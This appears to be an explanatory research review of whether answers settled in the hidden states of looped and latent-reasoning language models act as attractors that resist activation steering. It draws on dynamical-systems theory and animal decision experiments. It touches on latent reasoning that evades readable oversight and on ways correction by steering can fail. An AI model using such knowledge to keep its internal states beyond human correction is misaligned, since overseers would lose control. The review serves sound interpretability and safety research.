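# Do internal commitments in recurrent reasoning form attractors that resist steering?

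## Recurrent reasoning, steering and the question of commitment

In recurrent reasoning, an AI model updates an internal state many times before it produces a word. Most language models work through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps in readable text, called a chain of thought. When a model does this work by updating vectors of numbers instead, the process is called latent reasoning. An answer or a goal may settle in those numbers well before any word appears. If someone then alters the numbers to correct the model, the next update may preserve the change or erase it. It is not yet known which happens, or why. A settled answer might behave like an attractor, a state to which a system returns after a push.

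The question became practical in 2026, when researchers developed many more designs of this kind and a news outlet reported that OpenAI's Astra model used one. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes that report. The evidence comes from perturbation experiments in animals, small trained networks whose stable states researchers can compute, recordings of latent reasoning, puzzle solvers with rival stable answers, direct changes to hidden states, the timing of answers in written reasoning, and models that return to a task under steering.

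### Hidden states and layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each take in the vectors, mix in information from earlier tokens and output a revised set. A model's hidden state is the vector of internal activations it carries from one computing step to the next. In an ordinary transformer, every layer has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the state passes through each layer once. The state after the last layer determines a probability for each possible next token. Qwen3.6-27B, the standard model that Wang and Reid (2026) used as a baseline in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, has 64 layers, so any longer chain of computation has to go through a token that the model has written.

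Latent reasoners get around this limit by reusing the same layers. The three main ways of doing so differ in what counts as the state and in how often the prompt enters, and these differences matter a good deal for whether the state can settle.

### Looped language models

A looped language model, also called a recurrent-depth or depth-recurrent model, applies one block of layers several times to each token. Each pass through the block is a loop. Much of the evidence about these models concerns two systems, Huginn and Ouro.

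Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers. Two of them, the prelude, run once and turn the prompt into an encoded form *e*. Four more make up the core, which repeats. The last two, the coda, run once at the end and turn the final state into a prediction. The state starts as random noise, *s*₀, and each loop computes

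$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}),$$

where *R* is the core. With 32 loops the eight layers unfold into 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer applications.

That formula uses the encoded prompt *e* at every loop, which is called input injection. Geiping and colleagues justify it by analogy with gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps, each of which needs the data as well as the current guess. They wanted the core to arrive at the same final state from any random starting state, a property they call path independence. If the prompt entered only at the start, the final state would depend on the starting state. They also varied the number of loops at random during training so that the model would work with more or fewer of them later. They trained only the output that comes after the coda, so nothing in training requires Huginn's intermediate states to be readable.

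Ouro, from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), repeats its whole stack of layers. The larger of its two versions, with 2.6 billion parameters, passes the state through all 48 layers four times, for 192 layer applications. It has no prelude or input injection, so the prompt enters only once, as the starting state. Training computes the prediction error at the end of every loop, so the state at each of those points has to decode into a sensible next token, which gives Ouro something like a draft answer after each loop. A small learned gate can stop the looping early on easy inputs.

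Both models learned to loop from the start of their training, but that is no longer necessary. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) lists several methods for converting an ordinary pretrained model into one that refines its hidden state in loops. Other designs explicitly aim to make the state settle. In the Attractor Models of *Solve the Loop* (2026), a module refines the state until it has almost stopped changing, and the model decodes it only after that.

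### Small recursive puzzle solvers

A second family consists of tiny networks that take a puzzle, such as a Sudoku or a maze, and improve a solution over many rounds. These networks do not handle language.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced the first well-known example in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, usually shortened to HRM. It has 27 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 examples per task. HRM keeps two hidden states. A fast module updates the low-level state at every step, using the puzzle and the current high-level state. A slow module updates the high-level state once per cycle, using the low-level state that the fast module has reached. The answer comes from the high-level state. According to Wang and colleagues, the fast module settles towards a local equilibrium within each cycle, and the slow module's update then sends it towards a different one.

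Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, doubts that the settling is complete. In the configuration HRM used, the fast module gets only a handful of updates before training treats it as settled, and even in the longer run that Wang and colleagues plotted, the step-to-step change stayed well above zero. Her own Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) does not assume that the state settles. It uses a single two-layer network and two states, a proposed answer *y* and a latent state *z* that holds the intermediate reasoning. The network updates *z* six times given the puzzle, the current answer and the current *z*, then updates *y* once, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. On a set of hard Sudokus, TRM reached 87% test accuracy, compared with HRM's 55%.

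Commitment is easier to study in these solvers because the answer state decodes to a filled-in grid at every round, so a researcher can watch a proposed solution form, change or get stuck. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes two later variants that are designed to settle. Training for Equilibrium Reasoners aims to make correct solutions the states at which the updates come to rest, while the Contraction Mapping Model enforces convergence to a stable equilibrium.

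### Continuous thoughts

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which uses an ordinary transformer. Normally the model turns its last hidden state into a token and takes that token as its next input. Coconut instead uses the last hidden state directly as the next input, and Hao and colleagues call such a state a continuous thought. A marker after the question switches the model into this latent mode, and a second marker switches it back to language after a fixed number of thoughts. Training begins with ordinary written reasoning and replaces the written steps with continuous thoughts in stages.

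Hao and colleagues argue that a continuous thought can hold several candidate next steps at once and gradually drop the bad ones, whereas written reasoning has to pick one step and stick with it. If they are right, latent reasoning might commit later than written reasoning, not earlier as one might fear. Their evidence comes from GPT-2, a small and old model, on logic problems with at most six reasoning steps. Coconut also appends each new thought to the sequence and keeps the earlier ones available, whereas a looped model overwrites its state at each loop, so it is less clear what it would mean for Coconut's state to stop changing.

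### Steering

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its hidden states while it runs, usually by adding a chosen direction to them, without changing its weights. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" and recorded the activations for each at one layer. They subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, multiplied the difference by a number that sets the strength, and added the result at the same layer while the model processed a user's prompt. The unsteered model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult. With the love-minus-hate vector added, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

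Steering can be very effective. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. But according to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), success varies widely with the concept, the wording of the prompt, the dataset and the layer. Steering can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to attractors, and researchers have to rule these out before treating a failure as evidence of an attractor.

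An added steering vector passes through the remaining layers of an ordinary transformer once, but a looped model applies the same layers repeatedly, and each loop may shrink the vector. Adding the vector at only one step can therefore have a very different outcome from adding it at every step, even in the same model.

### Attractors, basins and commitment

A fixed point is a hidden state that the update leaves unchanged. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that all nearby states move to under repeated updates. The usual picture is a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley from anywhere on its slopes and rolls back after a small knock. The slopes that lead to one valley floor are its basin of attraction, which Complexity Explorer's *basin of attraction*, a glossary entry from the Santa Fe Institute, likens to the land that drains to a single low point. A basin's width is how far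 a single push must move the state to take it out of the basin, which depends on the direction of the push. Its depth is how hard it is for random noise to drive the state out.

Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, explain that this landscape exists in a strict sense for a class of networks with symmetric connections, which have an energy function on which the state always moves downhill. Looped transformers generally lack this symmetry, so the landscape is only an analogy for them, but the definition of an attractor does not require one.

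A recurrent model can reach an attractor without reasoning correctly, because a stable state may decode to a wrong answer, in which case it is called a spurious fixed point. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) interprets fixed points in looped models as the completion of reasoning. In its experiments on four-digit addition, however, some designs settle into poor states and lose accuracy as the loops continue.

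Commitment, by contrast, is the point after which the eventual answer or action no longer changes in the normal course of processing. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured it for yes-or-no questions by computing, at each token, how strongly the model favoured continuing with "yes" over "no". Their commitment time is the earliest token, before the answer is visible, at which the model favours its eventual answer by a set margin and never switches afterwards. This time can be identified only after a run has finished, and measuring it does not involve intervening in the model. When Zhang and colleagues steered the activations, the model's preference shifted but its written answer did not reliably flip. This might indicate resistance, but the steering might equally have been too weak or applied in the wrong place.

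### Four claims that need separate evidence

Saying that a model's answer has "locked in" could mean that the model's hidden state settles, that it attracts nearby states, that other stable states exist for the same input, or that it resists a particular push. The differences are easy to see in an imaginary model whose hidden state is a single number.

Suppose first that the update leaves the number as it is. A state of 0.3 stays at 0.3, so it has settled. If we nudge it to 0.4, it stays there instead of returning, so 0.3 is not an attractor. Watching a state can show that it settles, but showing that it is an attractor requires disturbing it or starting the model from different places. Some states may not settle at all. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran several looped models for 128 loops and found that Huginn's state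 quickly stopped moving while Ouro's kept drifting.

Now suppose the update moves the number halfway towards 1, a target set by the input. Every starting value converges to 1, and the number returns there after a single push of any size. The target is therefore the only attractor. It is an input-set fixed point, meaning the single stable state that an input determines. Path independence would give Huginn this kind of fixed point if the design worked perfectly, and a different prompt would move the target.

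An update that moves positive numbers halfway towards 1 and negative numbers halfway towards −1 has two attractors. For the same input, the state can settle at either one, depending on where it began. Such a system is called multistable. It makes sense to say that the model might have settled on something else only if the system is multistable.

Even in a system with more than one attractor, whether a state resists a push depends on both the state and the push's size, direction and duration. If this last system starts at 1, subtracting 1.5 once moves it to −0.5, and it then settles at −1. Subtracting 0.6 once moves it only to 0.4, and it climbs back to 1. But subtracting 0.6 after every update moves it to 0.4, then 0.1, then −0.05, and if the pushing stops there, the state still ends at −1. This dependence on history, in which a change persists after its cause is gone, is called hysteresis.

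The system with only one stable answer recovers from every one-off push, more reliably than the system with two. Under a sustained push of −0.6, it settles at −0.2, then returns to 1 once the push ends. A model that recovers from a single push may therefore be recomputing its answer from the prompt. Testing whether it had committed to one of several answers it could have reached requires a different experiment.

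## Theory: how a stable state responds to a push

A hidden state holds thousands of numbers, and a single update can mix all of them. The distinctions from the one-number examples still hold if we write the update as

$$h(t+1) = F(h(t), x).$$

Here *h*(*t*) is the hidden state after *t* updates, *x* is the encoded prompt and *F* is the repeated block. A one-off push changes *h* at a single step and leaves *F* alone, so the fixed points stay the same, but the push can change which one the state moves toward. A sustained push adds something at every step, which amounts to running a different *F*, so it can move or destroy the fixed points.

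### Small errors near a fixed point

In this notation, a fixed point *h*\* satisfies *F*(*h*\*, *x*) = *h*\*. The behavior near *h*\* depends on the Jacobian *J*, a table showing how much a tiny change in each entry of the state alters each entry after one update. If the state differs from *h*\* by a small error *e*, the error is roughly *Je* after one update, *J*²*e* after two, and so on.

Along certain directions, the eigenvectors, *J* multiplies the error by a number, the eigenvalue. The spectral radius, *ρ*(*J*), is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. If *ρ*(*J*) is below 1, every sufficiently small error dies out, a standard result that Yang and colleagues apply to looped language models. The local return rate is the speed at which this happens. In the long run each update leaves a fraction *ρ*(*J*) of the error, so a spectral radius of 0.2 means a fast return and 0.9 a slow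 one. If *ρ*(*J*) is above 1, some small errors grow, and the fixed point is not an attractor.

All of this concerns small errors. A steering vector may be large, and the response to a large push also depends on how *F* behaves far from the fixed point.

### When the input determines the answer

Suppose that, for a given prompt, one update always brings any two states closer together by at least some fixed factor *L* below 1:

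$$\|F(h,x) - F(h',x)\| \le L\,\|h - h'\|.$$

Such an update is a contraction. The contraction theorem goes back to Stefan Banach in 1922, and *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (Davydov and Bullo, 2024) gives the version for systems that update in steps. The distance between any two runs shrinks exponentially, and all runs approach the same fixed point. There cannot be two fixed points, because an update would leave both in place and the distance between them would not shrink, as a contraction requires. There is always at least one because each step of a run is at most *L* times as long as the step before, so the run converges to a point.

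After a one-off push of size *p*, at most *L*ᵗ*p* of the disturbance remains *t* updates later. Under a sustained push of size *s*, each update shrinks the existing displacement by a factor of *L* and adds at most *s*, so the total never exceeds *s* + *Ls* + *L*²*s* + …, which is *s*/(1 − *L*). In a contracting system, the effect of a single push therefore dies out, but a sustained push keeps the state displaced, and the displacement can be larger when *L* is close to 1. Changing the prompt also moves the fixed point. The state eventually depends on the input and not on where it started, which Davydov and Bullo mention is traditionally called the echo state property in recurrent networks.

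Complete forgetting is guaranteed only in the long run, and real models stop early. With *L* = 0.8, up to 41% of a push can remain after four updates, the number Ouro normally performs. A push near the end of the reasoning might change the answer simply because the model reads out the answer before the push has faded.

The theorem also gives a more precise reason for input injection. In a model like Ouro, where the prompt enters only as the starting state, *F* does not depend on *x*. If that *F* were a contraction, all prompts of the same length would eventually lead to the same state, and the information that distinguishes them would be lost. To avoid this, such a model has to stop before it settles, have many stable states, or keep some directions in which differences do not shrink.

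A looped transformer is not guaranteed to contract. Lam (2026), in *Energy-Entropy Regularization*, applied the theorem to a minimal looped transformer whose states have eight numbers per token, and derived a condition under which the loop converges to a unique fixed point. Attention mixes in information from other tokens, and the condition is harder to meet when it concentrates on a few of them. According to Lam, attention in practice often pushes states apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still settle.

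### When the past determines the answer

A multistable system breaks the theorem's assumption, because two states on opposite sides of a basin boundary move apart. In *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020) proposed the echo index, which counts the stable responses a network has to a single input sequence. An index of 1 roughly corresponds to the echo state property. Ceni and colleagues point out that some tasks need a higher index, although researchers had usually treated it as a sign of unreliability. For example, a network that keeps a running total modulo *N* has to respond to the same inputs in *N* different ways, depending on the number it started from.

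They also found that the index depends on the input as well as the weights. The same trained network can have two stable responses to one input and only one to another. Weak inputs can leave several stable responses, but the paper proves that strong enough inputs leave only one in the networks it considers. Any question about whether a model is multistable therefore needs to specify the prompts.

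### One example in full

The simplest network that shows both kinds of behaviour has one unit, which feeds its output back to itself:

$$h(t+1) = \tanh(w\,h(t) + s).$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The weight *w* sets the strength of the feedback, and *s* is an input, which we can also use as a sustained push. In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) analysed essentially this unit as a device for storing one bit, the sign of *h*.

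With *w* = 2 and *s* = 0, the fixed points solve *h* = tanh(2*h*), which gives 0, about +0.957 and about −0.957 (tanh(2 × 0.9575) = tanh(1.915) ≈ 0.9575). The slope of the update at a fixed point is *w*(1 − *h*\*²), which is the one-dimensional version of the Jacobian. At 0 the slope is 2, so each update doubles a small error and the point is unstable. At ±0.957 the slope is 2 × (1 − 0.9575²) ≈ 0.17, so each update leaves only about 17% of a small error and both points are stable. The unstable point at 0 is the boundary between their basins.

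If the state starts at +0.957 and receives a one-off push of −0.9, it drops to 0.06, barely positive, and the following updates take it to 0.11, 0.23, 0.42, 0.69, 0.88, 0.94 and back to 0.957. With a push of −1.0, it lands at −0.04 and moves the other way, through −0.08, −0.17, −0.32, −0.57, −0.81 and −0.93, until it settles at −0.957. The extra 0.1 reverses the final answer. The exact threshold for a negative push is 0.957, the distance to the boundary. A positive push of any size fades.

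The recovery from −0.9 starts slowly. Below about 0.44 the slope is greater than 1, so nearby states move apart at first, although all positive states eventually reach 0.957. Bengio and colleagues drew the same distinction between the whole basin and an inner region where errors shrink from the start. In the outer part of the basin, a little noise may carry the state over the boundary. A test of a single undisturbed recovery would miss this.

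### Sustained pushes and hysteresis

A constant push of *s* = −0.4 at every update moves the positive state to the solution of *h* = tanh(2*h* − 0.4), which is about 0.87, and the state stays there for as long as the push lasts. This shift is small, even though the push adds up over three updates to more than the one-off push that flipped the state earlier. But the state is now easier to dislodge, because the basin boundary has moved up from 0 to about 0.43. A further one-off push of −0.5 is enough to flip the state. Recovery is also slower, because the slope has risen from 0.17 to about 0.47.

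A stronger sustained push removes the positive state altogether. As *s* falls, the stable point and the boundary move towards each other, and they meet where the slope is exactly 1. This gives

$$2(1-h^2) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; h = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} \approx 0.707,$$
$$s = \operatorname{artanh}(0.707) - 2(0.707) \approx 0.881 - 1.414 = -0.533.$$

When the input is more negative than −0.533, no positive fixed point exists. Mathematicians call this disappearance a fold bifurcation. Bengio and colleagues state more generally that, for any *w* above 1, an input that stays below a critical size can never change the sign of the state, however long it lasts, and that this critical size increases with *w*.

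The push must also last long enough. With *s* = −0.6, the state falls from 0.957 to 0.87, 0.81, 0.77 and 0.74 over the first four updates, and it crosses zero on the twelfth. If the push ends after eleven updates, the state returns to +0.957, but if it ends after twelve, the state settles at −0.957. There is no positive stable state while this push lasts, even though the first four updates alone would suggest that the state is levelling off.

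After the flip, removing the push does not undo it. Even an opposite push of +0.4 only moves the state to −0.87, and restoring the positive answer takes more than +0.533. This effect is called hysteresis, and Lynch and Borresen (2016) demonstrated it in *Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules* with a similar one-neuron update. They raised the neuron's bias, a constant input, in small steps and then lowered it, starting each step from the last state of the previous one. Over part of the range, the upward and downward runs gave different states for the same bias. But in one case, the gap between the runs shrank when they used smaller steps. A researcher who changes a steering strength too quickly could mistake this kind of lag for hysteresis.

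With *w* = 0.8 there is no hysteresis. The slope never exceeds 0.8, so the update is a contraction, and for *s* = 0 the only fixed point is 0. A one-off push of −1.0 decays to −0.66, −0.49, −0.37 and −0.29 over the first four updates, and to −0.07 after ten. A sustained push of only *s* = 0.05 holds the state near 0.23, since tanh(0.8 × 0.229 + 0.05) ≈ 0.229. This is slightly below the theorem's limit of 0.05/(1 − 0.8) = 0.25. When the push ends, the state drifts back to 0.

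So a sustained push of 0.05 moves the state further when *w* = 0.8 than one of 0.4 does when *w* = 2, even though the *w* = 0.8 system recovers from any one-time push.

Strong feedback makes training harder, which was the main point of Bengio and colleagues' paper. Gradient descent works by tracing how a small change early in a run would have altered the result. At the stable states of the *w* = 2 unit, each update multiplies the effect of such a change by 0.17, so after ten updates about two parts in a hundred million remain. The contraction that protects a stored bit from noise also shrinks the gradient the network needs to learn what to store. Training can still produce self-sustaining states, but the shrinking gradient is a reason not to assume that it will do so over long runs. Engineers can also design these states into a network. In *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for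 long-lasting memory* (2020), a single feedback parameter switches a unit between one stable state and two, much as *w* does here.

### Return rate, width and depth can disagree

Return rate, basin width and basin depth are different quantities, and an attractor with a high value for one may have a low value for another. Calling one attractor "stronger" than another is therefore ambiguous without naming the quantity.

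In a simple example, the state is one number, and each update leaves a fraction *a* of any error, up to a distance *d*, where the basin ends. Each update also adds a random kick with standard deviation *σ*. Many series of kicks can carry the state to the edge. If we measure the size of a series as half the sum of its squared kicks, the smallest that reaches the edge has size *d*²(1 − *a*²)/2. This is the depth, and for weak noise the average escape time grows roughly like exp(depth/*σ*²).

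| Attractor | Error left after one update | Width | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| C | 5% | 0.5 | 0.12 |

C returns fastest, B withstands the largest single push, and A lasts longest under noise. With *σ* = 0.2, the exponential factor makes escape from A take about 18 times as long as escape from B and about 10,000 times as long as from C. Noise causes escape from B sooner than from A, even though B is wider, because B corrects errors so slowly that small kicks can add up.

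When a system has no energy function, researchers also define a state's depth by the least forcing needed to leave it along any path, called the quasi-potential. *Energy Landscape Reveals That the Budding Yeast Cell Cycle Is a Robust and Adaptive Multi-stage Process* uses it to measure how hard it is for noise to move a cell from one state to another, and *Dynamical landscapes of cell fate decisions* relates it to average escape times. However, *Climbing Escher's stairs* warns that we cannot always treat such a potential as a surface with a marble rolling on it. According to *Dynamical landscape and multistability of a climate model*, we also cannot always read barrier heights off a single global landscape when there are several attractors, so it is safer to measure each escape separately.

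Within a single basin that is about to disappear, the measures tend to move together. In the *w* = 2 example, the sustained push of −0.4 narrowed the basin and slowed the return, and at −0.533 errors no longer shrink. Climate scientists look for this critical slowing down as a warning of a tipping point. *A punctuated equilibrium analysis of the climate evolution of cenozoic* calls the idea attractive but notes that it comes from a one-dimensional picture, while the real system may have many dimensions. The same caution applies to a hidden state. Slower recovery under stronger steering would suggest that the current answer is close to becoming unstable, but the slow direction might be unrelated to the answer.

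### Lines, cycles and pushes that grow

With more than one number in the state, or with negative feedback, there are other possibilities that a simple push test could misread.

An update that leaves the first of two numbers unchanged and halves the second has a fixed point wherever the second number is 0. Together these fixed points form a line attractor. A push across the line fades, but a push along it keeps its full size. Pushing the state by 0.1 along the line at every update moves it by 1.0 in ten updates, with no minimum push needed and no limit to how far the state can move. The line attracts nearby states, although no single point on it does. Davydov and Bullo describe a broader class of "weakly contracting" systems, in which distances never grow but need not shrink, so the state can depend indefinitely on where it started. A model with a line attractor would be easy to steer along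 the line and hard to steer in every other direction.

A state can also be on an attractor without ever coming to rest. With *w* = −2, the tanh unit alternates between +0.957 and −0.957. Small disturbances of this cycle die out quickly, but the change at each step never shrinks, and the final sign depends on whether the number of loops is odd or even. Lynch and Borresen found such two-step cycles in their neurons, as well as quasiperiodic motion, which circulates without ever exactly repeating. A test that only checks whether the state stops moving would miss these attractors.

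Finally, a push can grow before it fades. Let the update be multiplication by

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so every disturbance eventually dies out. But a push of 1 to the second number feeds into the first, which goes through 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1.25 before it falls below 1 on the sixth update. Matrices like this are called non-normal. Their eigenvectors are not at right angles, and errors along them can partly cancel at first and then stop cancelling. In a nonlinear system with several attractors, this temporary growth might carry the state over a basin boundary that the original push did not reach. A small push in the right direction could then have more effect than a large push in another direction.

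Non-normality also complicates measurement. The update above is not a contraction in ordinary distance, but it becomes one if we count each unit of the second number as ten. Every update then leaves at most about 74% of the distance. *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) uses weighted distances for this reason, since a test based on ordinary distance can reject a stable network. The training method of Yang and colleagues penalises a large spectral radius. Calculating that radius exactly takes too much computing time, so the method estimates it from one step of repeated multiplication by *J*. For the matrix above, starting from a push to the second number gives an estimate of 0.99, about twice the true value of 0.5. Yang and colleagues accept noise in single estimates because they expect it to average out over many examples.

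### Hopfield networks and the cost of many attractors

The classic model with many attractors is the Hopfield network, which stores patterns as stable states and recovers them from damaged copies. It has *N* units with values *s*ᵢ of +1 or −1, and symmetric connections, so that *w*ᵢⱼ = *w*ⱼᵢ. Its energy is

$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\, s_i s_j.$$

The units update one at a time, each taking the sign of its total input Σⱼ*w*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ. If unit *i* changes by Δ*s*ᵢ, and no unit connects to itself, the energy changes by −Δ*s*ᵢ times that input. Δ*s*ᵢ has the same sign as the input, so the energy never rises. Because there are finitely many states, the network eventually settles in one where no single flip lowers the energy. *About Learning in Recurrent Bistable Gradient Networks* (2016) keeps the pairwise energy term, adds a second term that gives each unit two low-energy values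 of its own, and lets the states change continuously to lower the energy.

To store *p* random patterns in a network of *N* units, Hopfield's rule strengthens the connection between two units for each pattern in which they agree and weakens it for each in which they disagree. When the network is in one of the stored patterns, each unit receives a signal of about 1 in favour of its correct value, plus interference from the other patterns of typical size √(*p*/*N*). According to *A three-threshold learning rule approaches the maximal capacity of recurrent neural networks* (Alemi, Baldassi and colleagues, 2015), this rule can store up to 0.138*N* unrelated patterns in a large network, whereas the best possible rule could store 2*N*.

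Storing more patterns in a network makes each one easier to lose. Flipping 20% of the units in a 1,000-unit network reduces the signal from 1 to 0.6. With 50 stored patterns, the interference is about 0.22, and one round of updates leaves roughly 0.4% of the units wrong. With 138 patterns, the interference is about 0.37, and one round leaves 5% wrong.

Alemi and colleagues found the same trade-off with their own learning rule. They define basin size as the largest number of units that can differ from a pattern while the network still recovers it. Training that only makes each pattern a fixed point guarantees only a basin size of zero, so the network keeps a pattern when undisturbed but may not recover it after a single unit flips. To widen the basins, training has to make each unit's input exceed its threshold by a margin, which reduces the number of patterns the network can store.

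Evidence that a larger margin widens the basins of attraction is mixed. Heerema and van Leeuwen, in *Probing the basins of attraction of a recurrent neural network*, cite a 1997 study by Rodrigues Neto and Fontanari of networks with up to 24 neurons, in which a larger margin produced more attractors but apparently no wider basins. In their own network of 256 neurons, a larger margin did widen the basins, and in some cases so did building the network to recognise damaged patterns as well as clean ones. The smaller networks may be unrepresentative. These results don't transfer directly to looped language models, but they are a reason to doubt that, if a model had many rival stable answers to one prompt, each would strongly resist a push.

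### Telling the two kinds of stability apart

An input-set fixed point and a self-sustaining one can look identical during an ordinary run, and both recover from a small push. Four measurements separate them in the tanh unit:

| Measurement | Input-set (*w* = 0.8) | Self-sustaining (*w* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Start from many states, with *s* = 0 | All end at 0 | Positive starts end at +0.957, negative ones at −0.957 |
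| Settle, then apply a one-off push of −1.0 | Fades | Flips the state from +0.957 to −0.957 |
| Settle, then hold a push of −0.6 and release it | Moves to −0.86, then returns to 0 | Moves to −0.99, then stays at −0.957 |
| Settle with *s* = +0.5, then switch to *s* = −0.5 | Moves from +0.82 to −0.82 | Moves from +0.99 to only +0.80 |

Varying the starting state directly tests path independence, the property Huginn's designers wanted. If one prompt leads to several end points and each is stable, the system is multistable. Finding only one end point is weaker evidence of path independence, because all the starting states might lie in the same basin. Including states recorded while the model was heading for a different answer helps with this. The runs also have to be long enough to distinguish an attractor from a state that eventually decays. *Towards a mathematical framework for modelling cell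 fate dynamics* criticises biologists for assuming that a state which lasts must be an attractor, when it may be stable only for a long while.

A researcher needs to test one-off pushes of several sizes, because a single small push that fades is consistent with both columns. Direction matters at least as much as size. In a state with 2,500 numbers, a random push typically has only about 2% of its length along any one chosen direction, so a model could keep its answer after very large random pushes and still change it after a modest push toward a rival answer. A researcher should also push at different loops and allow the same number of updates after each push. Otherwise, a late push will seem more powerful because it had less time to fade.

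How a state behaves after a sustained push is released can show whether it is self-sustaining. If it is, the state should follow one path as the push is slowly strengthened and a different path as it is slowly weakened, and the gap between the paths should remain when the strength changes in smaller steps. If the state instead moves steadily with the push and stays wherever the push leaves it, that would point to a line attractor.

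Switching the input midway most closely tests whether a model will respond to new information after it has settled. The result should be compared with a fresh run on the new input. With *w* = 2, a run that starts at 0 with *s* = −0.5 settles at −0.99, while the run that had already settled under the old input stays at +0.80, so the same input leads to different states purely because of the runs' histories. The new input must also be moderate, because anything beyond −0.533 would have flipped the settled state and hidden the difference. In a looped model with input injection, the experiment means replacing the encoded prompt between two loops and keeping the hidden state. Ouro has no separate prompt to replace, so the nearest equivalent is to transplant part of the state from a run on another prompt, which is itself a one-off push.

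## Animal experiments: decisions that stop responding to evidence

Neuroscientists have run several of these tests on living brains. Typically, an animal receives noisy evidence for two options, such as clicks from the left and right, and earns a reward for picking the side with more. The animal often seems to decide before the evidence ends. Its brain activity may have reached an attractor by then, but the animal might also have stopped listening, or another part of the brain might be holding the activity in place. Recordings alone cannot fully distinguish these explanations, so some researchers have also changed the neurons' activity directly.

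### Two models of a decision

*Probabilistic Decision Making by Slow Reverberation in Cortical Circuits* (Wang, 2002) introduced an influential attractor model of decisions. The model simulates a task in which a monkey watches a cloud of dots, some drifting together and the rest moving at random, and judges the direction of the drift. The percentage of dots that drift together, called the coherence, sets the difficulty.

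Wang's network has two groups of excitatory neurons, one for each direction. The neurons in a group excite one another strongly enough to keep firing after the dots disappear. Both groups also excite a shared population of inhibitory neurons, which dampens both. If one group starts to fire slightly more than the other, the extra inhibition suppresses the other group, and the difference grows until one group fires at about 20 spikes per second and the other at about 3.

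Each of the two outcomes is an attractor. When Wang set the coherence to zero, so that neither direction was correct, the two groups fired at similar rates for several hundred milliseconds and then diverged. Over 1,000 runs, each group won about half the time, so the network is multistable. The winning group kept firing through a two-second delay without any dots, at a rate that did not depend on the coherence, so its activity preserved the choice but not the strength of the evidence for it.

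One group can also win without a lasting attractor. *A recurrent network mechanism of time integration in perceptual decisions* describes a simplified version of the model with two modes. One group wins the competition in both, but only one mode has attractor states that can hold the choice in memory. In *Rat Prefrontal Cortex Inactivations during Decision Making Are Explained by Bistable Attractor Dynamics*, Piet, Erlich and colleagues (2017) similarly describe a two-node attractor network that can accumulate evidence, sort it into categories or remember a decision, depending on its configuration.

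The main alternative to the attractor model is the drift diffusion model, which tracks a single number that rises with evidence for one option and falls with evidence for the other. When the number reaches an upper or lower bound, the animal commits. The bound is absorbing, meaning that nothing, including later evidence, can move the number away from it. An attractor resists change less strongly. The one-unit network with *w* = 2 kept its positive state under a sustained push of −0.4 but lost it after twelve updates under −0.6. An absorbing bound would have held under both.

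Both models predict that ordinary evidence eventually stops affecting the decision. To tell them apart, researchers need to track how neural activity changes over time or perturb it.

### Recording the moment of commitment

Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) reconstructed this movement in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*. They trained 12 rats to hold their noses in a central port while clicks played from the left and right, and then to turn towards the side that had played more. The clicks came at random times, at about 40 per second in total, for 0.2 to 1 second. The ratio between the two sides ranged from 39:1 on the easiest trials to 26:14 on the hardest. Each probe recorded an average of 318 neurons per session, in six regions of the frontal cortex and the striatum, which lies deeper in the brain.

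Luo and colleagues assumed that a few hidden variables, *z*, could explain the shared activity of these neurons, and that the variables changed over time according to

$$\dot z = F(z,u) + \text{noise},$$

where *u* stands for the clicks. This *F* plays the same role as the repeated block of a looped model. Nobody knows the *F* of a rat's brain, however, so they trained a deep-learning method called FINDR to estimate it from the spikes and the click times. Between clicks, activity follows *F*(*z*, 0), which they call the autonomous dynamics. The difference *F*(*z*, *u*) − *F*(*z*, 0) is what a click adds. Plotting each of these as arrows at many values of *z* gives a flow field, a map of how fast and in which direction the activity would move from each point.

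Two variables were enough to describe the data well. Early in a trial, the autonomous dynamics were slow and the clicks caused most of the change in activity, with left clicks pushing it one way and right clicks the other. Later, the autonomous dynamics dominated, moving the activity nearly at right angles to its first direction, and further clicks had little effect. In one representative session, the average path ran almost straight for 330 milliseconds before it turned. Luo and colleagues found a consistent change from input-driven to autonomous movement across the 27 sessions they analysed in this way.

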